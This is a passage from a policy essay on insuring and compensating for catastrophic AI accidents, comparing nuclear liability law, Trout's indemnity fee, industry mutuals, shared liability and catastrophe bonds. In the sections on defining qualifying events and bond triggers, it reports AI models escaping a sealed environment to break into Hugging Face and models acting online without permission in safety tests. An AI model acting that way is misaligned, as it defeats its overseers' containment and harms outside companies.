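Trout finds more broadly that insurers price catastrophic risks quite well when they cover them knowingly, and badly when they haven't noticed them. The history of terrorism insurance supports the second point. Before September 2001, insurers largely included terrorism cover in ordinary policies without charging extra for it. After paying $32.5 billion in claims for the attacks, they restricted the cover or stopped selling it. Building projects stalled because lenders required the insurance, and in 2002 Congress created a federal backstop to make it available again. Britain had gone through something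 similar in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market.

That history complicates the first half of the finding, because many insurers did not price terrorism risk at all once they recognised it. Trout's evidence on knowingly covered risks comes only from those that insurers agreed to take on, usually with a low limit. The main nuclear example, the accident rate of one in 400 reactor-years, came from policies that paid only the first layer of any loss. It is reasonable to infer from this evidence that insurers could learn to price the first few hundred million dollars of losses from an AI accident, but not the next hundred billion.

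No private insurer could have paid a meaningful share of a $16 trillion pandemic loss, however accurately it had priced the risk. CSIS lists pandemics alongside nuclear accidents and terrorism as risks for which private insurers have needed a government backstop, but all of its examples are nuclear or terrorism schemes.

Silent cover means insurers could still face unexpected losses from AI, as they did from terrorism. The disputes that follow may resemble the one over the NotPetya cyberattack, in which the drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over about $1.4 billion of damage. The insurers argued that the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A hospital or small business might not survive that long without payment.

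### Could the developers pay for a catastrophe themselves?

If insurers won't pay, victims will have to rely on what the developer owns. In January 2026, Trout warned that a large enough catastrophe would leave AI companies judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owed, and described start-ups spending capital extraordinarily fast. Anthropic, at least, has since become much richer, with $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Williams adds that at the end of June only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves.

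The table compares that cash with the most insurance a developer could probably buy, using losses of several sizes.

| Loss | Size | Share that $500 million of insurance would cover | Share that $131 billion of cash would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 33% | All |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 5% | All |
| Insured losses from September 2001 | $32.5 billion | 1.5% | All |
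| A hypothetical AI catastrophe | $500 billion | 0.1% | 26% |
| Covid-19, United States only | $16 trillion | 0.003% | 0.8% |

Anthropic is not judgment-proof for an accident on the scale of NotPetya, because it could lose the full $10 billion if a court held it liable. This weakens one common argument for making the richest developers buy insurance. At the limits now available, a policy would add less than half of one percent to what victims could collect from Anthropic's cash.

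Anthropic could not readily use its stock market value to pay for the $500 billion catastrophe. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, three and a half times the loss. But that figure is mostly investors' estimate of future profits, which Anthropic can't pay to victims. It would have to sell new shares or borrow just after its product had caused a disaster, when customers would be leaving and regulators might have ordered it to switch its models off.

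Suppose the company's value fell by 80%, to $350 billion including its cash, before subtracting the victims' claims. Even if the victims took over the entire company, they would be $150 billion short. Selling assets would not help much, because a model that has just caused a catastrophe may be worth very little. Rival developers would probably be in trouble too, so there might be few buyers for the company's other assets.

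Victims would also have to share the $350 billion with Anthropic's unpaid suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and US bankruptcy courts generally give accident victims and suppliers the same priority unless a supplier holds collateral. The suppliers could resell much of that computing power, which would reduce their claims. If those claims came to $200 billion, everyone would get half of what they were owed, and the victims would receive $250 billion of their $500 billion.

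An advantage of liability insurance is that the money normally goes to people with claims under the policy, not to the developer's other creditors. But if victims were owed $500 billion, $500 million in coverage would pay them only a tenth of a cent for each dollar owed.

Google has even more cash than Anthropic, and its advertising business would probably survive an AI accident, although it could try to keep the liability inside a subsidiary. A start-up with a few billion dollars might be unable to pay for the damage from another NotPetya. The gap between the harm such a company could do and the money it could lose is already as wide as the one Shavell described.

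## What would a Price-Anderson scheme for AI look like?

Private insurers will probably sell a frontier developer no more than about $500 million of cover, but a catastrophe could cost a thousand times as much. Several authors want to fill the gap with a law modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. According to CSIS, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as reactor operators must.

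Cristian Trout described the most detailed design in two short papers in 2024. One deals with catastrophes that insurers could at least partly cover, and the other with those that no insurer could bear. Trout was an independent researcher at the time but now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

### Liability for "Critical AI Occurrences"

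Trout proposes that frontier developers bear "limited, strict, and exclusive" liability to outsiders for Critical AI Occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would also have to insure against that liability. Each part of the plan has a counterpart in nuclear liability law.

| Part of the plan | Effect | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Victims need not prove that the developer was careless | The defences that operators waive after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" |
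| Exclusive liability | Victims can sue only the developer | Channelling of claims to the reactor operator |
| Limited liability | The law caps total damages | The liability cap |
| Compulsory insurance | Every frontier developer carries cover | The primary layer |

Under Trout's plan for exclusive liability, victims would have no claim against anyone except the developer. If a hospital disabled a model's safety checks and the model then harmed thousands of patients, the patients could not sue the hospital. This goes further than nuclear channelling, under which a valve maker stays legally responsible but the operator's cover pays any damages the valve maker owes.

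The developer might still be able to recover money from the hospital. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that exclusive liability usually limits only whom the victims may sue, and leaves the developer free to seek repayment from others. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, protects the valve maker from such claims.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects exclusivity in a model bill it published in July. Frontier developers would face strict liability, but victims would keep their existing claims for negligence and defective products, so the patients could sue the hospital as well. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, twice as long as the nuclear waivers allow. The bill would also void contracts that force someone else to pay a frontier developer's liabilities.

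Trout puts the liability on developers because they can usually prevent a catastrophe most cheaply. Users have less influence over what a model does as it becomes more autonomous, and they often know much less about it than the developer does.

Trout wants a liability cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, and suggests that raising it far beyond, say, $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. The paper does not specify how much of that liability developers would have to insure; a $500 million policy would cover 0.25% of $200 billion.

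In the nuclear scheme, retrospective premiums from the other operators supply about 97% of the money. Trout's 2024 plan has no such premiums, although it suggests that developers might insure one another through a mutual. Without a mutual or something similar, the plan copies the nuclear scheme's liability cap and channelling but omits its main source of compensation.

Trout's case for compulsory insurance rests partly on Shavell's argument about firms that cannot pay for the harm they do, and also on the "winner's curse". In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize is worth. Similarly, the AI developers that pull ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger.

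Suppose one of two equally capable developers thinks its next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the other thinks the chance is 0.1%. The more worried developer spends longer on safety and falls behind. If both have to buy insurance, an outsider's estimate of the risk sets the price for each, so the optimist can no longer act as if the risk costs it almost nothing. The argument is good in principle, but it needs premiums much larger than those insurers now charge.

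### What would count?

Trout suggests that a Critical AI Occurrence could be defined by the size of the loss, a particular technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the people and things affected (such as critical infrastructure).

Trout's definition includes events that "easily could have" caused catastrophic losses, which would fix one weakness of the nuclear rules. The waivers didn't take effect after Three Mile Island because too little radiation escaped. An AI accident that came equally close to disaster could still qualify under Trout's definition, but a threshold based only on actual damage would have the same weakness as the nuclear rules.

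The choice of criterion would have decided how the law treated the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models stole nothing and touched no customer data, so the incident would have fallen far short of any threshold in the billions. It would easily have met a test of whether a model had escaped from a sealed environment and attacked another company.

That test could cover a great many events, however. CSIS also cites August findings from the UK AI Security Institute, whose safety tests found models from OpenAI and Anthropic acting online without permission in 10 of 122 runs. None of the summer's break-outs did substantial harm, and developers would owe little for near misses. But exclusive liability would come with the designation, so a broad test would take away people's right to sue anyone but the developer over fairly minor incidents. Someone has to decide which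 events qualify, as the NRC does for reactors, but Trout's paper names no equivalent body for AI.

### An indemnity for losses nobody can insure

Insurance can do little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurers too. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) therefore proposes a compulsory government indemnity, which he calls the AI Disaster Insurance Program. He argues that governments might as well charge for this protection because they already provide it for free, since no government can credibly promise to ignore the victims of a major disaster or let a critical industry collapse.

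Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The size would be measured in effective compute, the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a survey of experts would supply the odds. In the simplest version, the fee would be

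fee = chance of the disaster × harm it would do,

added up over all the disasters in the survey.

Suppose the only disaster in the survey would cost $1 trillion, and the experts estimate a 0.1% chance that a model of a given size will cause it. The fee for training a model of that size would be $1 billion. Research that convinced the experts the chance was only 0.05% would save the developer $500 million on each training run. That is enough to influence a developer's decisions, unlike a $30 million insurance premium.

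The same formula produces very large fees when the disaster is human extinction. If each death counts as a $1 million loss, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. If the experts put the chance of extinction at one in a million per training run, the fee would be $8 billion. At one in 10,000, it would be $800 billion, about six times Anthropic's cash, which would in effect forbid the run.

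Neither answer is outlandish. Dario Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Even if a thousand training runs shared that risk equally, each would carry a risk of at least one in 10,000. So the survey's results could determine whether frontier AI development continued at all, even though experts' estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude.

The government could not pay anyone after an extinction either, so for that risk the "indemnity" is a tax on creating the risk. Trout acknowledges that the whole scheme can be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others.

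### Paying experts to be honest

The developers know most about their own models, so Trout wants them in the survey along with outside experts. But they would be helping to set a fee they have to pay, and nobody can check their answers against the facts. To encourage honesty, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004.

Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Leaving aside some refinements, such as a separate reward for accurate predictions, the score is

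score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share).

In a hypothetical survey, 100 experts answer whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster within five years. Thirty say yes. On average, those 30 expected 32% of the group to say yes and the other 70 expected 15%, so the group's average prediction was about 20%. The government pays $10,000 per point.

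| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% | +0.41 | $4,055 |
| No | 70% | 80% | −0.13 | −$1,335 |

The minority does better here because its answer was surprisingly common. (The government could add a flat fee so that nobody actually lost money.)

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert whose honest answer is yes expects 32% of the group to agree, but also expects the people who disagree to guess much lower, which would bring the average prediction down to about 20%. The expert therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted and to score about +0.45.

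An expert whose honest answer is no expects only 15% to say yes. They also know that people who say yes will predict a higher share, which would raise the average prediction to about 17.5%. They therefore expect a score of −0.16 for "yes" and +0.03 for "no", so they too should answer honestly, even though "no" loses money this time.

The method works only if each expert believes that enough of the others will be honest, and even honest answers can be wrong. Scores don't depend on whether the disaster happens, so the method can be used for events that have never occurred. But for the same reason, 100 experts who have all overlooked the same danger will be paid as usual.

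### How the survey could go wrong

A developer will not raise its own fee in return for a payment of a few thousand dollars. In the $1 trillion example, suppose 99 respondents put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and the hundredth, a developer, puts it at zero. The average falls to 0.099% and the developer saves $10 million.

Trout suggests either making the payments vastly larger or ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's own fee. The second option is much cheaper, but the answer would still count towards its rivals' fees. If the developer said 1% instead, the average would rise to 0.109% and each rival would pay $90 million more for a run of that size. Trout sees this as useful because it gives developers a reason to break any agreement to understate the risk. But it rewards overstating the risk just as surely as counting a developer's answer towards its own fee rewarded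 understating it. Setting the fee by the median answer would be a simple improvement, since one extreme answer barely moves a median.

Trout's main protection is to make sure that the vast majority of respondents are independent experts with no conflict of interest. That may be hard, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer or might like to. Even an expert with no financial interest has a good reason to overstate the danger if they want AI development to stop, because a high enough fee would stop it.

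The survey is also vulnerable to collusion between respondents. Trout would fine colluders heavily and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. He would also ban participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. If everyone had just read a poll in which 30% said yes, everyone would predict 30%. If 30% then said yes, the score would be ln(1), which is zero, and honest answers would earn nothing. But this ban would not stop a university or a newspaper from publishing its own poll, and large surveys of AI researchers already exist.

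Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. The supporting study he cites, which Prelec co-wrote in 2013, appeared in a marketing journal, and using the method to set charges worth billions of dollars would be very different.

Even if everyone answered honestly, the fee might not reward careful development. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fee for depending only on a reactor's power. But his sample question is about the chance of disaster from "an AI trained on compute *x*", regardless of who trains it. If the government set the fee that way, a careful developer would pay much the same as a careless one for a training run of equal size. To avoid the flaw in the nuclear fee, the survey would have to include questions about particular developers or safeguards.

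The fee scale would also stay fixed between surveys, perhaps for a year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. Charging for effective compute would account for some of this growth, since bigger runs and better algorithms both raise the fee, but the fee might not reflect a new danger until the next survey.

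### Matching money for safety research

Under a fee of this kind, safety research by one developer lowers the charge for all of them, so each would prefer to let the others pay for it. Trout would use the fees to match developers' own spending through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many contributors:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)².

If five developers each give $1 million to a project, the square roots of their contributions add up to 5,000, and squaring that sum gives a total of $25 million. The developers pay $5 million and the government adds the other $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the total is $5 million and the government adds nothing.

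A developer could cheat by splitting its $5 million among five apparently separate donors to bring in the same $20 million. The fund would need checks against this and against groups of donors backing one another's projects. Trout thinks the projects would need little vetting, because developers would choose the research most likely to reduce their fees. That seems too trusting, because the fees depend on what experts believe, and research can reassure experts without making models safer.

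Trout would give the programme an expiry date, as Price-Anderson has, or a way to shift the risk to private firms over time. He does not intend either of his schemes to replace regulation.

### Four other plans

Other authors focus less on pricing than on the order in which different groups would pay. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers, drawing on crop insurance and medical malpractice as well as nuclear power. CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also propose layered schemes.

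| | Stetler | CSIS | Trout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Compulsory private insurance | Private cover, roughly $500 million | Traditional insurers |
| Pays next | An industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe | An industry pool in the low tens of billions | Developers jointly, perhaps through a mutual, with some help from catastrophe bonds |
| Pays last | Federal reinsurance | A federal backstop | A federal backstop |
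| What the government gets | Safety practices as a condition of cover | Private money that is lost before public money | Security and transparency rules, and perhaps contributions |

Stetler's middle tier would absorb the smaller, more regular losses and leave the extreme ones to the government. Price-Anderson's retrospective premiums do nearly the opposite, since operators owe them only after a very large accident. Under Stetler's scheme, developers would have less reason to police one another over catastrophes, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Stetler relies instead on the conditions for joining, which the government could tighten as it learned more, and presents this approach as an alternative to licensing AI models.

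*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) also proposes a scheme modeled on Price-Anderson, with a pricing method and government oversight, but considers a wider range of harms, including those from medical risk tools and self-driving cars. Insurers struggle to price these harms, and government support is meant to let the technology develop while still compensating victims. These examples make a weaker case for a nuclear-style scheme, because the harm from a wrong diagnosis or a car crash is usually small enough for private insurers to cover, and they can learn the odds from experience.

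CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but hold it in reserve. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state insurance commissioners would map which losses businesses can no longer insure. The law would define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event, as the Treasury Secretary does in the US terrorism insurance programme. CSIS fears that if the definition is vague, lawsuits over what counts will take up the AI programme's first decade. It cites Merck's long dispute over the "act of war" exclusion as a warning.

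Waiting for data would help Congress more with ordinary AI losses than with a $100 billion disaster. CSIS also argues that if the optimists are right about private insurance, the backstop would never be used and so would cost nothing. That does not follow, because a catastrophe could still happen even if private insurers covered everyday claims well. A free promise to pay for a catastrophe would also be a subsidy before one happened, as the nuclear cap is.

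Trout and colleagues want the government to act sooner. They point out that the attacks of September 2001 destroyed lives and property worth about $56 billion in 2026 dollars, while the total economic cost was about $150 billion. They blame most of the difference on fear, and some on the sudden loss of terrorism cover. They argue that the best time to commit to a backstop is before a disaster, while the government can still demand something in return, such as better security from developers or a fee for the promise. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private tester could provide.

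The sums in these plans are rougher than they look. CSIS attributes its figures of $500 million and the low tens of billions to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But Trout and colleagues give $500 million as the size of the nuclear primary layer, put the nuclear industry's layer at about $13 billion, and describe the proportions of their AI layers as "illustrative". They do say that private markets could just about cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions, which may be where the larger figure comes from. (The paper has 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and universities, and being listed does not mean that they endorse all of it.)

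CSIS and Trout et al. also describe the nuclear scheme as having a federal layer on top, which it no longer has for large reactors. Their AI backstop would therefore be more generous than the protection a large reactor gets today. It would be closer to the 1957 Act, with an industry pool added beneath the federal layer.

### An illustrative case with five developers

As an illustration, the developer responsible for an accident might have $2 billion of insurance, after which five frontier developers, including that one, would each owe up to $10 billion. As in the nuclear scheme, liability would be capped at the total of the two layers, here $52 billion.

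| Damage | Insurance pays | Five developers pay | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion ($1.6 billion each) | None |
| $50 billion | $2 billion | $48 billion ($9.6 billion each) | None |
| $150 billion | $2 billion | $50 billion ($10 billion each) | $98 billion |

The $2 billion of insurance is already optimistic, since it is four times what Trout thought insurers would offer a developer. Trout and colleagues think businesses using AI agents could buy cover in the billions by 2030, though, if insurers work together.

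With a federal backstop, taxpayers would pay some or all of the $98 billion. Without one, victims would go unpaid even if the developer responsible could afford to pay them. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would still have $121 billion after paying its $10 billion share.

A pool of five developers is much more fragile than the nuclear pool, which has 95 reactors by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's count. If one developer cannot pay its $10 billion share, the pool loses a fifth of its money, and the developer most likely to fail is the one that has just caused the disaster. If the owner of a single reactor fails, the nuclear pool loses about 1%, though the failure of a utility that owns several reactors would cost more. Each developer's share is also far larger than it would be in a pool of 95, whose members could raise the same $50 billion by paying $526 million each.

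But the small pool gives each developer a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose one of them could halve a 1% chance of causing the $50 billion accident. That would reduce the expected damage by $250 million, and the developer itself would save $48 million of that, or about 19%. In the nuclear example with $10 billion of damage, the operator of a single reactor kept only 1% of the benefit. The other four developers would together save $192 million, so they would have good reason to monitor the fifth if it gave them access.

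Victims might wait a long time for the money. Nuclear operators pay at most about 16% of the maximum premium in any one year. Under the same rule, each developer would pay up to $1.6 billion a year. These payments and the insurance would together provide about $10 billion in the first year after a $150 billion disaster, and the developers would still be paying in the seventh year.

Charging every developer the same amount would also be harsh on small ones. A $10 billion bill that Anthropic could pay from cash might bankrupt a start-up. The nuclear scheme partly avoids this by charging per reactor, so utilities with more reactors owe more. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes something similar for AI. If a developer could not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the others would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness, judged by measures such as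 compute, model size and AI revenue.

In a pool of $50 billion, a developer with 40% of the total risk score would owe up to $20 billion and one with 2% would owe up to $1 billion. This reduces the burden on the start-up, but the pool would then depend even more heavily on its largest member. If that developer caused the accident and went bankrupt, the pool would lose $20 billion of its $50 billion.

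## Could developers be made to put up money without a liability cap?

In the five-developer example, a $150 billion accident leaves victims $98 billion short, while the developer that caused it could still have $121 billion in cash. This happens because of the cap, which neither insurance nor pooling requires. Without a cap, the insurers would pay $2 billion, the developer all $131 billion of its cash, and its four rivals the remaining $17 billion, or $4.25 billion each. The developer would probably go bankrupt, but the victims would be paid in full.

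Insurers don't need a liability cap because each policy already has a limit. An insurer that sells $500 million of cover owes at most $500 million, however much a court awards. Car insurance works this way. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) points out that nearly every US state requires car owners to carry insurance. A driver who does more damage than the policy covers still owes the rest. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants the same rule for AI developers, with compulsory cover and no immunity.

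Removing the cap only helps up to the point where a developer becomes judgment-proof. A company that expects to win its lawsuits has little to insure against, so insurance also does little if courts rarely hold developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this last point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

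### A mandate that no insurer could meet today

Trout's 2025 article contrasts a bad insurance mandate with a good one. The bad one requires a wide range of AI developers and business users to each buy about $100 million of cover, from any insurer and with many exclusions. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business, put little work into estimating the risk, and exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, so no outside insurer would inspect them.

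The better mandate applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, but each developer must carry at least $2 billion of cover. The policy can't exclude harms that insurers usually refuse to cover, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological weapons attack. The insurer must have a high financial strength rating and can't be a captive that insures only its parent.

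Insurers are unlikely to offer much more than $500 million in coverage, so a developer that needed $2 billion couldn't buy it. Somebody would have to create a new insurer. Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to the developers that own it, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association, in which regulators make insurers share a risk that none of them wants. The association would probably charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents.

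Either body would have a monopoly, a handful of customers and one kind of risk to study. It couldn't sell cheap policies and learn the odds from claims, as insurers often do in a new market, because the first claim might be for $2 billion. If neither body got started, the mandate would stop frontier development. Trout calls that a pyrrhic victory, though some people who fear AI catastrophes would welcome it.

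Cover of $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at the 6 to 10% rate that Trout thought insurers might charge for a smaller policy. The price could well be higher, but $200 million is only 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

The mandate creates ordinary moral hazard for a developer as rich as Anthropic, because insurance reduces what the developer loses from an accident it causes. Anthropic could pay a $2 billion claim out of its $131 billion in cash, so without insurance it would bear the whole loss. Suppose instead that five developers each put $400 million into a mutual, and one of them causes a $2 billion accident. That developer loses its $400 million and the other four lose $1.6 billion between them, so insurance has cut the responsible developer's loss by 80%.

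Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard but argues that good inspection can more than make up for it. Even well-funded developers may take too little care, because they are racing for customers, their founders tend to be optimists, and each would like its rivals to pay for safety research. For the richest developers, the case for the mandate therefore depends almost entirely on how good the inspectors are. A large deductible would help, because the developer would still pay the first part of any claim itself.

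Negligence law could also give a mutual the wrong incentive. Courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore hold down claims by making sure everyone meets the existing standard and nobody raises it. It would have little reason to pay for research showing that all its members should be doing more. Trout recommends strict liability partly for this reason, since a developer then pays for the harm however common its practices are.

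### How an AI mutual would work

In September, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company made the case for a mutual again in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that existing liability law can't manage frontier risks, because courts are slow and poorly equipped and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers. Few produce an expert account of what went wrong. Their mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents, and pool money for safety research.

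The July report by Trout and colleagues describes the mutual as a group captive, which differs from the captives that the mandate bars because no single developer controls it. Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise, but Trout and colleagues don't expect them to supply most of the money, which would have to come from the developers.

A mutual with so few members would struggle to be independent of them. If one developer supplied 40% of the money, the mutual could hardly afford to expel it. A developer that disliked an inspection could also threaten to leave, unless the law required it to have cover and it could get none elsewhere. NEIL, the utilities' mutual, has power over its members because they are in that position. If the law didn't require developers to have cover, an AI mutual would probably be much weaker.

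Shipping is an older example of rivals insuring one another. British shipowners founded their first mutual club in 1855, after a change in the law exposed them to claims that ordinary insurers would not cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million, buy reinsurance that reaches $3.1 billion per claim, and have agreed to contribute more after that, up to about $9 billion.

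Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and hiring. Each pool would include companies that sell AI systems and companies that use them, and would pay the first $50 million of a claim. The pools would share the next $450 million and buy reinsurance above that. Membership would be compulsory above a certain level of use, to stop careful companies from opting out and leaving only careless ones in the pool.

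The shipping clubs show that competitors can run a mutual for a very long time. They are weaker evidence that a mutual could raise enough money, since the $9 billion that most of the world's shipping can raise would not have covered the NotPetya cyberattack. They also don't show that a mutual can work without a liability cap, because maritime law generally lets shipowners limit what they owe according to the size of the ship.

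### Making rivals pay for a bankrupt developer

A mutual pays the first part of a loss, whereas under the Lawfare plan, shared residual liability, a developer's rivals would pay the last part, which the developer can't cover. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) models the plan on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers pay the claims that a failed insurer leaves behind.

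Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage. It pays $20 billion and goes bankrupt, and its four rivals owe the other $80 billion in proportion to how risky they are. If their shares of the total risk score are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion.

Retrospective premiums also make rivals pay, but on quite different terms.

| | Nuclear retrospective premiums | Shared residual liability |
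|---|---|---|
| When rivals start paying | After $500 million of insurance | After the responsible developer runs out of money |
| What the responsible company pays | The same per reactor as everyone else | Everything it has |
| What sets each rival's share | The number of large reactors it runs | An estimate of how risky it is |
| The most each rival can owe | $158 million per reactor, plus the surcharge | No fixed maximum |

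Now suppose the developer could halve a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion accident. That would reduce expected damage by $500 million. The developer would save $100 million of that and its largest rival $160 million, so the rival would gain more from the precaution than the company that has to take it. Under ordinary law the rivals would save nothing, and victims would get the other $400 million of the benefit.

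The developer's incentive doesn't change, because it still loses everything before anyone else pays. Friedman compares its solvency to a deductible. He also considers starting the rivals' payments earlier, for instance if the failing company were close to a breakthrough in safety or a foreign competitor might buy its assets. The rivals' money could then be a loan. The breakthrough exception would be easy to abuse, since any developer in trouble could claim to be near one.

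Friedman would set the risk scores by formula, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits sets banks' charges, but inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue mostly measure a developer's size. Unless the formula also counted audit results, a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

The industry's assets could also shrink just when victims needed them. When one insurer fails, the others usually carry on, but after an AI catastrophe, customers might abandon every developer at once, and investors might refuse to lend to any of them. If the rival that owed $32 billion could raise only $10 billion, the remaining three would owe another $22 billion, and one of them might fail too. Capping what each rival owes would stop the chain of failures but leave some victims unpaid. This cap would be much narrower than the nuclear one because it would not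 have to protect the developer that caused the accident.

### Would rivals watch one another?

Friedman's main hope is that developers who pay for one another's disasters will try to prevent them. The $160 million in the example gives the largest rival a good reason to care about prevention, but that may not lead to effective monitoring.

One obstacle is free-riding. If monitoring the risky developer cost $200 million a year and halved the danger, it would save the four rivals $400 million together but less than $200 million each, so each would prefer to let the others pay. They could solve this by splitting the bill in proportion to their liability. The largest would then pay $80 million to save $160 million, and the smallest would pay $20 million to save $40 million. Four companies can probably reach such a deal, but a group of forty might not.

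In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman (2025) expects developers to form mutuals voluntarily for this purpose. Many of the largest US law firms have done so, although they compete fiercely and could buy commercial insurance. Members of an AI mutual might get basic cover for meeting minimum safety standards and more cover for exceeding them.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Shared liability gives rivals a reason to inspect a developer's laboratory but no right to do so, and the details that matter for safety may also be valuable trade secrets. A developer would be foolish to let a competitor's engineers study its unreleased model. It might admit independent auditors who reported only whether it had passed, but its rivals would then have to trust a result they couldn't check.

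Developers that learned of a danger would also need somewhere to report it. INPO could take its warnings to the NRC, but an AI developer that found a rival taking reckless risks might have no equivalent regulator to tell. Going to the press could look like an attempt to win customers.

Competition law is the remaining obstacle. An agreement to test models for six months before release may be a sensible precaution, or it may be a way for the leading companies to avoid competing on new products. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements, because they weigh such agreements' benefits against their harm to competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. Afroze also wants qualified immunity for mutual pools. Either exemption would need limits, especially if cover were compulsory, because existing developers could otherwise keep a start-up out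 of the market by refusing to insure it.

Together, these obstacles make spontaneous monitoring unlikely. Shared liability would work better alongside a mutual insurer with its own inspectors and a regulator that could act on their findings. The nuclear industry ended up with a similar arrangement.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly sum called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond matures.

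The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a large reward for such an uncertain risk. It calculates the coupon as

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss.

With a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10 to 14% a year, or five to seven times the expected loss. A developer that wanted $100 million of cover for three years might pay 12%, or $12 million a year and $36 million in total. If the catastrophe happened in the second year, the full $100 million would go towards the damage.

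Investors in catastrophe bonds hand over the money in advance, so nobody has to collect it from them after an accident. In this respect the bonds are more secure than the nuclear second layer, which relies on operators' promises to pay. But paying in advance makes them expensive, because every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of capital. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

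They would not raise much for AI at first. In an example from the AI Frontiers proposal, five developers each pay about $10 million a year, which at these prices would buy the whole group $350 million to $500 million of cover, no more than the primary layer at a single nuclear site. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The word "bond" is misleading here, because investors, not the developer, lose their money when the developer's model causes harm. The developer's incentive to be careful comes from the coupon it pays, which would rise or fall with a Catastrophic Risk Index based on independent safety audits. If the safest developer paid 10% and the riskiest 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year, an amount Anthropic took in about every half hour in the third quarter of 2026.

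Everything also depends on the event that triggers the payout. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set amount | Closely matches the harm for which the developer is liable | Victims and investors may wait years |
| Someone detects a defined event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources | Fast | The event may not match the harm |
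| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | A careful developer's bond may pay for a careless rival |

A trigger that depends on a court ruling could tie up investors' money for years. Litigation over Three Mile Island lasted 24 years. A trigger based on detection could pay within days, but it is easy to write badly. If it depended on a model gaining unauthorized access, it might have paid out for the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage, but it would not pay if a terrorist used a model's advice to make a deadly virus.

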